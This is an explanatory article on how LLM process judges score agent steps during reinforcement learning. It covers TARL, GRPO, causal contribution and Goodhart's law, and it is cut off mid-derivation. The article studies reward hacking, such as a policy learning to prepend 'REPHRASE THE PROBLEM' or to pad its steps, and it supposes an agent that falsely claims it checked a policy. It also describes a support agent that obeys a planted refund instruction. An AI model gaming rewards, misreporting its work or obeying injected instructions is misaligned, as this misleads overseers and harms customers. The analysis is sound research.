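# When LLM judges reward agent steps that look competent rather than steps that change the outcome

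## What is a process judge, and how does its score reach the agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as database queries or shell commands, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers often improve such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make it more likely to act as it did in the high-reward attempts. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives the probability of each action in each situation. An outcome reward is given once per attempt and depends only on whether the agent completed the task. Process rewards are given for individual steps within the attempt, often by a second model called the process judge.

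The judge can give a high score to a step that looks skilled, for example because it is fluent and on topic, even if the step makes no difference to whether the agent succeeds. This error is easy to overlook. Training on such scores teaches the agent to produce more steps that look skilled, while its success rate may stay the same or even fall.

### One attempt, one reward

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Multimodal Tool-Use Agents*, trained an agent to serve an online shop's customers. In one task, a customer wants to swap a small green backpack for a large navy one, and a wired mouse for a wireless one. Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer. The agent has to find the order, look up the replacement items, get the customer's consent and call the tool that makes the exchange. Each action is a step, and the full sequence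 of actions and results is the trajectory. An attempt may run to 30 steps.

At the end, a rule-based program compares the tool calls that changed the shop's database with the task's correct calls. A complete match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The tasks follow τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents, which also checks the agent's replies for expected content. Tan and colleagues left that check out of training because its result depended too much on phrasing. The agent's messages to the customer therefore affect the score only through the database changes they lead to.

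Suppose the agent picks the wrong mouse at step 19 but does the other 29 steps correctly. The attempt gets a reward of 0, which applies equally to all 30 steps. A successful attempt's reward of 1 likewise applies to every step, including detours and idle steps. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this problem, Zhang (2026) reports that a model's solution to a mathematics problem runs from about 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) to 30,000 or more, while an agent's trajectory takes 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. It is less certain how poorly a single reward works for such long attempts. Zhang estimates at one point that the learning signal per action is roughly a hundred times noisier at 100 turns than in a single-turn task,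 but later cautions that no universal multiplier of this kind holds, which is the safer claim. The RAGEN experiments, which Zhang describes, provide direct evidence of trouble, because agents with only sparse feedback at the end of an attempt drifted into repeating the same safe actions.

### Two kinds of judge

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define a process reward as

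r_i = R(p, τ_1 … τ_(i−1), τ_i)

where p is the problem, τ_i is step i and R is the scoring model. The score of a step depends on the problem, on the steps before it and on the step itself.

A process reward model, or PRM, is a language model that developers fine-tune on labelled steps to score new ones. The labels record either whether a step is correct in itself or how likely it is to lead to a right final answer, and the two can differ. Math-Shepherd, an early system for mathematics, labelled a step by having a model finish the solution several times from there and checking how many of the final answers were right. In mathematics, this only requires generating more text. For an agent, each attempt means running the environment again, with its databases and web pages. AgentPRM, a later system for agents, avoids most of this work by learning to predict success from one state to the next.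 Zhang cites a reported eightfold gain in sample efficiency over the approach of finishing the task repeatedly from each step.

The alternative is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the trajectory together with a scoring guide. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) gives such a guide for an agent that answers questions by searching. Intermediate turns score between −1 and 1. Correct formatting adds 0.1, incorrect formatting subtracts 0.2, and a search result that helps towards the known answer adds 0.3. Formatting and usefulness therefore count towards the same score, so someone who sees only the total can't tell which of them produced it.

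A PRM needs many labelled steps before it can score anything, whereas a judge that writes out its reasons takes longer to produce each score, as Liu, Xu and colleagues point out.

### What the judge in TARL receives and returns

Tan and colleagues' method, Turn-level Adjudicated Reinforcement Learning (TARL), uses GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge. The judge receives the full conversation and the ground-truth annotations for the task. This makes judging easier because it can compare the agent's choice of mouse with the right one, and it can see steps 6 to 30 when it scores step 5.

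The judge gives each step one of three scores. A step scores 1 if the agent executes it correctly. It scores 0 if it has a minor problem that the agent later corrects, or if it goes wrong because of an earlier serious error. The serious error itself scores −1, for example when the agent picks the wrong item after faulty reasoning or cancels an order that should stand. The judge may give at most one −1 per attempt, so later steps that follow from the mistake do not add further large penalties.

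Tan and colleagues combine the marks with the outcome. Success adds 10 points, and a mark of −1 subtracts 5. The remaining marks add at most 5 points in total, however long the attempt is. (The paper gives their scaling factor as 1/T for an attempt of T steps, but its totals require 5/T.) A flawless attempt scores 15. A success with minor flaws scores between 10 and 15, and a failure with one serious error scores between −5 and 0. A failure in which the judge finds no serious error scores between 0 and 5. Tan and colleagues describe these failures as rare and often due to unclear or invented replies from the simulated customer.

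### From marks to an update

The total still has to change the policy. For their main results Tan and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. The advantage of attempt i, which sets the direction and strength of its push on the policy, is

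A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Only the comparison matters. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how a completion ranks against its peers from the same prompt.

Every token in attempt i then receives the same A_i. Let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the attempt. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

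min(ρ·A_i, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i)

where clip holds ρ within a narrow band around 1. A positive advantage raises the probability of the attempt's tokens and a negative one lowers it, and the clipping removes the incentive to move far in one update. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Tan and colleagues sampled four attempts per task, few enough to work through by hand. In this invented example, each attempt has ten steps, so a mark of 1 is worth half a point.

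| Attempt | Task completed? | Judge's marks | Advantage, outcome only | Total with marks | Advantage with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | ten 1s | +1.00 | 15 | +1.01 |
| B | yes | eight 1s, two 0s | +1.00 | 14 | +0.87 |
| C | no | eight 1s, two 0s | −1.00 | 4 | −0.47 |
| D | no | four 1s, five 0s, one −1 | −1.00 | −3 | −1.41 |

With the outcome alone, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so both successes get +1 and both failures get −1. With the marks added, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is about 7.43. Successes still rank above failures because the 10 points for success outweigh the marks. But training now discourages attempt C less than half as strongly, because the judge found nothing seriously wrong with it. This reduction is sensible if C failed because the simulated customer was confused. If the judge overlooked an error, training now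 penalizes that error too little.

The marks have far more influence when all four attempts end the same way. Suppose all four succeed, three with 15 points and one with 14. With outcome reward alone, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With the marks, the three flawless attempts get +0.58 each and the fourth gets −1.73. The fourth attempt is penalized more than failed attempt D was, although it succeeded and had only two minor blemishes. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever differences exist, and here they all come from the judge. The same happens on a hard task where every attempt fails.

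TARL with GRPO adds the judge's marks for individual steps into one total, so all ten steps of attempt A receive the same +1.01. Tan and colleagues also tried rewarding each turn separately. They used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates a separate advantage for each token, and attached each mark to the last token of its turn. Training became unstable, and the reward during training fell below that of PPO with no judge. They suspect that this version relies too heavily on the judge being right about each turn. If so, adding the marks together protected the agent from some of the judge's mistakes.

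Other designs do let the scores reach individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that standardises all step scores in the group and gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, add two advantages together, one for the attempt and one for the step:

A(step) = A(attempt) + α·A(step score)

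with α set to 1. Their step scores come from a reward model that learns from pairs of better and worse attempts and gives no written verdict, but the sum works the same way for any scorer. Take a step in a failed attempt with an advantage of −1. If its score lies 1.2 standard deviations above the average, its advantage is +0.2, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. A good step in a doomed attempt deserves this, and a step that merely reads well gets it too.

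### The reported gain

Before training, Qwen3-8B completed 42.6% of τ-bench's retail tasks. GRPO with outcome reward alone raised this to 51.3%, and adding TARL raised it to 53.9%. When Tan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems into the training, it reached 57.4%. The "over 6%" improvement in their abstract is the difference in percentage points between this last figure and plain GRPO, so it includes the effect of the mathematics. Without the mathematics, the judge added 2.6 points. Adding mathematics without the judge left test performance about the same as with plain GRPO, so the judge and the mathematics seem to help each other.

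A second experiment, with a model that handles speech, isolates the judge's effect better because both versions trained on mathematics. In this experiment, TARL raised the success rate from 34.8% to 37.4% when the customer spoke and from 31.3% to 36.5% when the customer typed.

The differences are all in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they are small, and the results tables give one figure per method with no error range. This is common in the field. Zhang audited the reporting in 27 papers on agents and found evidence from repeated training runs in only 9. The annotations probably also matter a good deal, because GPT-4.1, the judge, completed only 60.9% of the retail tasks when it acted as the agent. Without the correct tool calls, it would be scoring work that it often cannot do itself. Even a judge that has them returns only one number per step. *Why Multi-Step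 Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) argues that such numbers are coarse and often miss subtler errors in reasoning or tool use, and proposes written feedback instead.

### How widespread the practice is

TARL belongs to a large and recent family of methods. Zhang's survey collects 69 papers on credit assignment for language models from January 2024 to July 2026. Of the 56 that propose a core method, 31 deal wholly or partly with agents. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in full, 32 offer a mechanism for cases where intermediate steps can't readily be checked. Some of these mechanisms are judges, such as the fixed language model in CriticSearch, which reviews a finished search session, given the correct answer, and scores every query. Others derive a score from the policy's own probabilities. Zhang warns that the 42 papers are not a random sample.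 A count of papers also shows what researchers are trying, which may differ from what companies run.

### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A judge's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Zhang classes all such scores as proxies until someone calibrates them against what happens when the agent continues from a step or acts differently there. Before training, score and success may well rise together across the agent's attempts. Training then favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour that was rare at the start and raises the score without improving success. Liu, Xu and colleagues report that PRMs often help when a developer uses them to pick the best of several finished answers, but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. There they may suffer severe reward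 hacking, in which the policy gets a higher score without doing the task better.

In the shop, for example, the agent could restate the customer's request, check the returns policy, list the available mice neatly and ask a polite question, all without error. But whether the exchange succeeds depends on one item code, and the list doesn't affect whether the agent gets that code right. If the judge rewards the list anyway, the agent learns to write lists that don't change the outcome.

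A judge that has the correct answers can still reward steps that don't change the outcome. TARL gives its top mark of 1 for correct execution, so a correct step that changes nothing gets the same mark as the step that settled the order. The 5-point cap limits what an agent could gain by adding such steps, but the agent could still gain something, because a single 0 lowers the score by half a point in an attempt of ten steps and by a quarter of a point in one of twenty.

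## How can a step look competent and change nothing?

Surface competence is whatever makes a step look skilled to a reader, such as fluency, tidy structure, confidence and relevance to the task. Step correctness means that the step contains no errors when judged on its own. Causal contribution is how much taking the step, rather than some stated alternative at the same point, changes the agent's chance of success. The neat list of mice in the shop looked competent and was correct, but it made no causal contribution because the exchange would have gone the same way without it.

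### Correct steps in failed attempts

Human labels show that an agent can fail a task even when many of its steps are correct. Annotators for *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tasks that require tools. In failed attempts at BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, 64.3% of the steps were correct. In successful attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, 12.4% were incorrect. Of the five models that produced the attempts, the small model Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. It tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could make many mistakes.

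These figures don't measure contribution, because a correct step in a failed attempt may have raised the chance of success before a later step ruined it. The labels also combine correctness with contribution. A step gets +1 if it is factually correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. The annotators read each attempt to decide whether a step advanced the task, and did not rerun the attempt with a different action.

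*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search a code repository for the files a repair must change. It points out that annotators may consistently judge a step defective even though the step has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

### The definition

The contribution of an action a, compared with K alternatives b_1 to b_K, is

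C(a) = p(a) − [p(b_1) + … + p(b_K)] / K

Here p(x) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it returns to the situation just before the step, takes action x, and then continues to the end under the same policy. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who wrote the survey) uses this definition with four alternatives in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to do things such as open a drawer. Researchers estimate these probabilities by restoring the environment and running it forward many times.

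The definition holds fixed only what happened before the step, but TARL gives its judge the whole conversation. According to He and colleagues, later actions and the final outcome are partly consequences of the step, so taking them into account changes the question.

### An invented household task

Suppose an agent has to find a spare key and hang it by the front door. All the numbers here are invented.

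At step 3 the agent inspects the hall shelf, lists every object on it and notes that the key is not there. From there it succeeds 60% of the time. It would also have succeeded 60% of the time if it had gone to the kitchen or looked under the doormat instead. The inspection therefore adds 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 to the agent's chance of success.

At step 9, having used up several turns, the agent opens the drawer under the bathroom sink, an odd place to look for a key, and gives no reason. The key is there, and the chance of success is now 0.90. After the four alternatives it would have been 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, an average of 0.50, so opening the drawer contributes 0.40.

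Two more steps complete the set:

| Step | How it looks | Success after it | Mean after alternatives | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a note giving the key's location | Good | 0.85 | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| Inspects the hall shelf | Good | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Opens the bathroom drawer | Bad | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Tries to open a drawer that is already open | Bad | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A step can also lower the chance of success. For example, the agent might write a confident summary that wrongly rules out the upstairs rooms. If its chance of success is then 0.25, and the alternative steps average 0.55, the summary contributes −0.30.

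Opening the drawer scored 0.40 partly by luck, since the agent could not have known the key was there. Contribution measures what an action did in this house, not whether it was a wise choice.

The formula also uses the probability of success after the original action, not the attempt's actual result. If the attempt succeeded, subtracting the alternatives' 0.60 from its outcome of 1 would credit the shelf inspection with 0.40, all of which belongs to later steps. Shah (2026) describes the same problem in *Causal Agent Replay*, a method for tracing an agent's failure to particular steps. An irrelevant early step can seem to matter because rerunning the attempt from there gives the decisive later step another chance to go differently. Haiyue Zhang avoids this by rerunning the original action as well as the alternatives.

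### Hard cases

**The outcome is already settled.** If the agent drops the only key down a drain, its chance of success falls to zero and stays there, so every later step contributes 0, however careful it is. Correctness labels for these steps vary by scheme. Fan and colleagues give −1 to every later step that depends on the error, until the agent corrects it or moves to an unrelated part of the task. TARL gives such steps 0.

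In Shah's main example, a support agent reads a customer message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The confirmation may be well written, but the money has already gone. Shah also regards the tool call as a mechanical consequence of the earlier decision. Whether the call matters, though, depends on which alternatives it is compared with. It contributes almost nothing if they are sampled from the same policy after the decision, since nearly all of them will be the same refund, but it accounts for the whole loss if the alternative is a forced refusal.

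**Either of two steps is enough.** Suppose the house has two spare keys and the agent picks up both. Picking up the first makes success certain. Without it, the agent would have found the second with probability 0.70, so the first pickup contributes 0.30. The second contributes 0, because success was already certain. If the agent would always have found the second key without the first, both pickups would contribute 0, even though the agent needed one of the keys to succeed.

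The same structure causes double counting when both steps go wrong. Shah built an artificial test in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both fail. The total effect was 0.91, which is consistent with each step having a 0.30 chance of failing when the policy chooses again. If the policy redoes only one step and the other stays wrong, the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.30. Each step therefore seems to have an effect of 0.70, and the two add up to 1.40, more than the total effect of 0.91.

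Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a participant's effect over all the orders in which participants could join. The probability of a bad outcome is 0.09 when neither step is fixed at its bad choice, 0.30 when one is, and 1 when both are. A step therefore adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, an average of 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third step. The formula used here cannot divide blame between steps because it only compares actions at a single step.

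**Some steps help only if a later step uses them.** Suppose a key lies on top of a tall cupboard and the agent picks up a stool. Climbing on the stool makes success certain. If the agent doesn't climb, its chance of success is 0.20, whether or not it has the stool. An agent that climbs half the time succeeds with probability 0.60 after taking the stool, so taking it adds 0.40. An agent that climbs only 5% of the time succeeds with probability 0.24, so the same action adds 0.04.

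**A weak model can't use a good step.** *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of solving 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. A good step doubles the first equation and subtracts the second, which gives x = 1. A bad step claims that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. A weak model struggles to finish from either step, so neither changes its chance of success much. A very strong model notices the error and solves the problem from both, so neither step matters for it either. A model in between succeeds only after the good step, so the difference between the steps shows up only in that model's outcomes.

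### Which policy, and compared with what?

The alternatives affect the result as much as the policy does. Suppose we replace one of the actions that left success at 0.50 in the bathroom with pulling the whole drawer out, which also finds the key and raises success to 0.90. The mean of the alternatives rises to 0.60, so opening the drawer now contributes 0.30. If all four alternatives abandoned the search, it would contribute 0.90. Haiyue Zhang's score is likewise an average over four particular alternatives, not over everything the agent could have done. If a turn from the earlier recorded attempts had fewer than four distinct alternatives, the study counted its contribution as undefined.

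Chenchen Zhang points out in the survey that changing the reference actions, the policy that continues from the step, the time limit or the test of success changes the quantity being measured. The claim "This step contributed 0.40" is therefore incomplete without these choices. It can also go out of date during training, because the continuing policy keeps changing. For example, picking up a stool becomes worthwhile once the agent learns to climb on it.

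### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the quantities involved. The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the chance of success from there if the policy continues as usual. Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in s. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the advantage of a single step, whereas GRPO's advantage compares whole attempts. It is closely related to contribution, but its baseline is the policy's own mix of actions, including the action under examination. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a), and the alternatives have the weights that the policy gives them, then

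A(s, a) = (1 − π(a)) · C(a)

Opening the bathroom drawer has a contribution of 0.40. Its advantage is 0.36 if the policy opens the drawer 10% of the time, but 0.04 if the policy opens it 90% of the time. The step is equally important in both cases, but a policy that nearly always opens the drawer has little left to learn there.

Many PRM labels measure Q, which practitioners often loosely call value. Math-Shepherd's label is the share of sampled completions that end in the right answer, which estimates the chance of success after the step. This includes the chance the agent already had before the step, so a step that does nothing in an easy problem can score higher than a very helpful step in a hard one. For example, the shelf inspection would get 0.60, while a step that raised the chance from 0.10 to 0.45 would get only 0.45.

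Setlur and colleagues show how this can affect beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few, two in their example. One partial solution has a 0.60 chance of success, and its three possible next steps lead to 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70. The other has a 0.30 chance, and its next steps lead to 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25. Ranking by chance of success keeps the steps that lead to 0.70 and 0.55. The search therefore keeps a step that lowered the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 and discards one that raised it from 0.30 to 0.50.

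In mathematics, a developer can recover a step's advantage by subtracting the previous step's Q from the current step's, because the only change between steps is added text. An agent's environment responds between steps, so the same subtraction mixes the effect of the action with the luck of the response. For example, opening a drawer can turn up a key or nothing.

### The argument for rewarding progress

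Setlur and colleagues propose that a process reward should measure progress, by which they mean advantage. But using the policy's own advantages as an extra reward achieves little. A standard policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy to raise its expected reward, already uses those advantages when it learns from outcomes, so adding them again pushes the policy in the same direction. A poor policy also fails from almost any point, so its advantages are close to zero on most steps.

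They therefore measure progress with a different model, the prover, which continues from each step in place of the policy. The reward for a step becomes

Q_π(s, a) + α·A_μ(s, a)

where π is the policy, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of the progress term.

One simple prover makes K attempts with the policy and succeeds if any attempt does, so Q_μ = 1 − (1 − Q_π)^K. Suppose the policy's chance of success is 0.05 after one step and 0.20 after another, a gap of 0.15. With K = 4, the prover's chances are about 0.19 and 0.59, and the gap grows to 0.40. With K = 32, they are about 0.81 and nearly 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.19. Setlur and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran beam search with a small Gemma model, where K = 4 worked best of the values they tried between 2 and 32.

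Their theorem explains why strength alone doesn't make a good prover. For a small update in an idealised setting where all advantages are known exactly,

improvement ≥ c · (variance of A_μ + average of A_μ·A_π)

where c is a positive number that depends on the learning rate. The variance is large when the prover separates the policy's possible steps clearly. The other term is positive when prover and policy tend to agree on which steps help. A model weaker than the policy can satisfy both conditions. In the beam-search experiments, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than a prover of the model's own size did.

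In practice, they train a verifier to predict the prover's advantages. Reinforcement learning with this verifier raised test accuracy by more than 7% over training with a model that scores only complete answers, and needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy. Earlier automated PRMs had gained only 1–2%. These gains are substantial, but they come from mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

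When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's chance of success, Q_μ, instead of its advantage (the change in that chance after a step), the policy learned to begin every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover is as likely to solve the problem after the restatement as before, so Q_μ is high and the useless step earns a reward, even though its advantage is about zero. This happened in several training runs. An appendix to the 2024 preprint of *Rewarding Progress* prints four of these answers, only one of which is right.

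The restatement was rewarded because the score included a chance of success that the step had done nothing to create, not because a judge liked its style. A judge that rewards surface competence can also give credit to a step that changes nothing.

The preprint notes that if training could compare every possible action in a situation, rewarding Q_μ or A_μ would have the same effect, because they differ by an amount that is equal for all actions there. Problems arise because real training tries only a few actions and reinforces whichever ones earned some reward. Haiyue Zhang uses the same mathematics to make the converse point that adding an amount that depends only on the history can reorder the scores of steps at different points in an attempt without changing the expected update. A score can therefore rank steps badly by contribution and still train a policy well.

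### The case for rewarding correctness anyway

The older argument for checking steps is that a right answer can hide faulty reasoning, as the survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) notes. For agents, safety makes the argument stronger. Fan and colleagues observe that a model can often go back and fix a mathematical error, whereas an agent may already have sent the wrong email or deleted an essential file.

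A step's measured contribution reflects such harm only if the test of success detects it. In TARL's shop, the test compares changes to the database. An agent that exchanges the backpack without asking leaves the same database as one that first gets the customer's consent. Asking for consent therefore contributes nothing to measured success, and an agent rewarded only for contribution has no reason to keep asking. The developer could add consent to the test, but is unlikely to think of every such requirement in advance.

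Correct steps can also help the people who supervise an agent. A clear account of what the agent has checked may not affect the outcome, but it lets someone notice a mistake or take over halfway through. The account must be accurate to help in this way, so fluency alone would not justify a reward.

A step that contributes nothing in training may still help on other tasks. Suppose that in one house out of ten the key is on the hall shelf, hidden behind a vase, and a careful inspection raises the success rate from 0.30 to 0.90. The inspection contributes nothing in the other nine houses, so its average contribution is 0.06. A reward for contribution would give the inspection some credit if the agent trained on all ten houses, but none if it trained only on the other nine. In that second case, a reward for careful work might preserve a habit that the agent will need later, though it would take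 an experiment to find out whether the habit carries over.

The main reason for caution, given by Setlur and colleagues, is that a model may need to take trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers an answer. Penalising all of them could stop it from exploring. The neutral label in *AgentProcessBench* partly addresses this by sparing reasonable exploration that leads nowhere. Rewarding every correct step has the opposite problem, because it would also reward steps like the list of mice, which is correct but doesn't change the outcome.

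The safety argument supports penalties for serious errors, such as the 5 points TARL subtracts, but gives much less support to TARL's bonus for each step that is merely correct.

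## Why can training on a correlated score lower success?

Before training, a judge's score may predict success quite well. An agent that understands its task usually writes orderly steps and finishes the job, while a confused agent tends to do neither. Understanding causes both the orderly steps and the success, so the two are correlated even if orderly steps do nothing to help the agent succeed.

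Take 100 invented attempts at the shop's exchange task. In half of them the agent has read the order correctly.

| | Tidy attempts | Successes among them | Untidy attempts | Successes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order understood (50) | 45 | 36 | 5 | 4 |
| Order misread (50) | 15 | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| All (100) | 60 | 39 | 40 | 11 |

Tidy attempts succeed 65% of the time and untidy ones 27.5%. But an agent that understood the order succeeds 80% of the time whether or not it is tidy, and one that misread it succeeds 20% of the time either way.

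The correlation helps a developer who runs the agent several times and keeps a tidy attempt, raising the success rate from 50% to 65%. If training makes the agent tidy every time and changes nothing else, success stays at 50%. If the extra writing also uses up turns, and the two success rates drop to 70% and 15%, overall success falls to 42.5%. This may partly explain why PRMs have helped more with choosing among finished answers than with reinforcement learning.

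Success may still rise at first. The agent had understood the order in three quarters of the tidy attempts, so early updates also reinforce whatever it did to understand it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as training continues, optimisation moves probability towards surface features that merely accompany success, because they are easier for the policy to produce than better reasoning. The policy also starts to produce kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the score is least reliable on those.

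### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that break the link between a proxy and a goal.

The regressional variant needs only random error. If the score equals true quality plus noise, the attempts with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. When quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an attempt that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in true quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking basketball players by height alone, and regards it as the easiest variant to handle, since the developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. This noise makes the gain smaller than the score suggests, but it doesn't turn the gain into a loss. The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions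 whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the agent outside the range of behaviour where the score correlated with success. For example, attempts in which the agent checked its work once or twice may have succeeded more often, and the judge gives credit for checking. After training, the agent might check fifteen times and reach the 30-step limit before it has exchanged anything. A judge that stays fixed while the policy changes is vulnerable to this problem, and *RewardFlow* (2026) gives the same warning about fixed step scorers in general.

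The causal variant arises when someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters the grades, which does nothing for the pupils' learning. An agent that writes neat lists because lists score well is doing much the same. Essay-marking software has a similar weakness. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) report in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that computer-generated gibberish gets good marks if it contains enough sophisticated words.

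In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals deliberately misleads the judge. For example, it might write that it checked every item against the returns policy when it never opened the policy.

The causal variant fits the shop best, because training changes the tidy look directly without changing the understanding. The fit is imperfect because in Manheim and Garrabrant's basic version, the person who relies on the metric also intervenes, whereas here the developer only rewards the score and the policy intervenes. They call the second arrangement the "cobra effect", after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent finds a cause of the metric that had not varied before and changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant list this under the adversarial variant, although they describe it as a form of causal Goodhart. The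 mechanism matches a process judge well, but the word "adversarial" may mislead. A policy can learn to write lists because updates reinforced the attempts that contained them, even if it has no goal of its own and does not represent the judge.

The correlation can fall even when training does no harm. If training taught the agent to understand every order, 90% of its attempts would be tidy and 80% would succeed. Tidiness would no longer predict success, because the remaining failures would be unrelated to tidiness. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar point about pupils whose scores on two tests become less closely related after they learn general test-taking skills. A developer therefore has to measure success directly.

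### How much weight is too much?

Most training pipelines keep the outcome reward and add the judge's score to it:

reward = success + w · score

where w is the weight of the score. Imagine that the agent could settle into either of two policies. A direct policy succeeds 60% of the time with a mean score of 0.2, and a showy one succeeds 45% of the time with a mean score of 0.8.

| Weight w | Direct policy's mean reward | Showy policy's mean reward |
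|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The showy policy lowers success by 0.15 and raises the score by 0.60, so it gets more reward once w exceeds 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. This threshold is lower when the loss of success is smaller. If showiness lowered success by only one percentage point for the same gain in score, a weight above 0.017 would be enough. Small losses are therefore hard to prevent by choosing a modest weight.

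TARL, the method from the shop example, gives 10 points for success and at most 5 for the marks, which corresponds to w = 0.5. With these invented policies, the direct one would average 10 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.2 = 7 points and the showy one 8.5. If every failure also incurred the 5-point penalty for a serious error, the direct policy would average 5 and the showy one 5.75. TARL ranks every successful attempt above every failed one, but that doesn't guarantee that the policy with more successes has the higher average. A judge with access to the right answers would probably not give a terse but successful agent marks as low as 0.2, so the danger in TARL is smaller than this arithmetic suggests.

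A low weight w on the judge's score also protects less under GRPO than the table suggests. When all attempts in a group end the same way, their rewards differ only by the judge's scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels w, so the judge has the same influence at w = 0.01 as at w = 1.

### Paying by the step

The table used each policy's mean score per step. Some designs sum the scores instead, which also rewards length. If the direct policy takes 10 steps and the showy one takes 25, their summed scores are 2 and 20, and the showy policy earns more once w exceeds 0.15/18, or about 0.008. If both took 10 steps, the threshold would be 0.025, three times as high.

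The direct agent could also raise its summed score by taking more steps, without becoming any showier. Adding 20 idle steps that score 0.2 each would raise the sum from 2 to 6 and leave the mean at 0.2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task. A bonus that the agent can collect only once per milestone doesn't grow with extra steps, though it can still change which attempts score highest.

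Averaging step scores stops rewarding length itself, but an agent can still raise its average by adding useless steps that score above it. For example, if ten steps score 0.2 each, adding ten polished but useless steps that score 0.8 raises the average from 0.2 to 0.5. Summing scores rewards an agent for stopping early if the scores are mostly negative. The baseline can also penalise answers with more steps, as one did in *Stop Summation* (2025), where the model learned to put everything into a single very long step.

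### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

A version of this problem appeared long before language-model agents. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Klassen (2016) gives a simpler example in lecture slides on the theory that explains this. Every move loses 1 point, and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward therefore gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever gains 1 point per round trip.

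The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a guess at how promising the situation is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. With γ = 1 the bonus is simply the change in potential. In Klassen's example, a move back now loses the 3 points that the move forward gained, so a round trip costs 2 points, as it did without any bonus.

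Over a whole attempt, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses:

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

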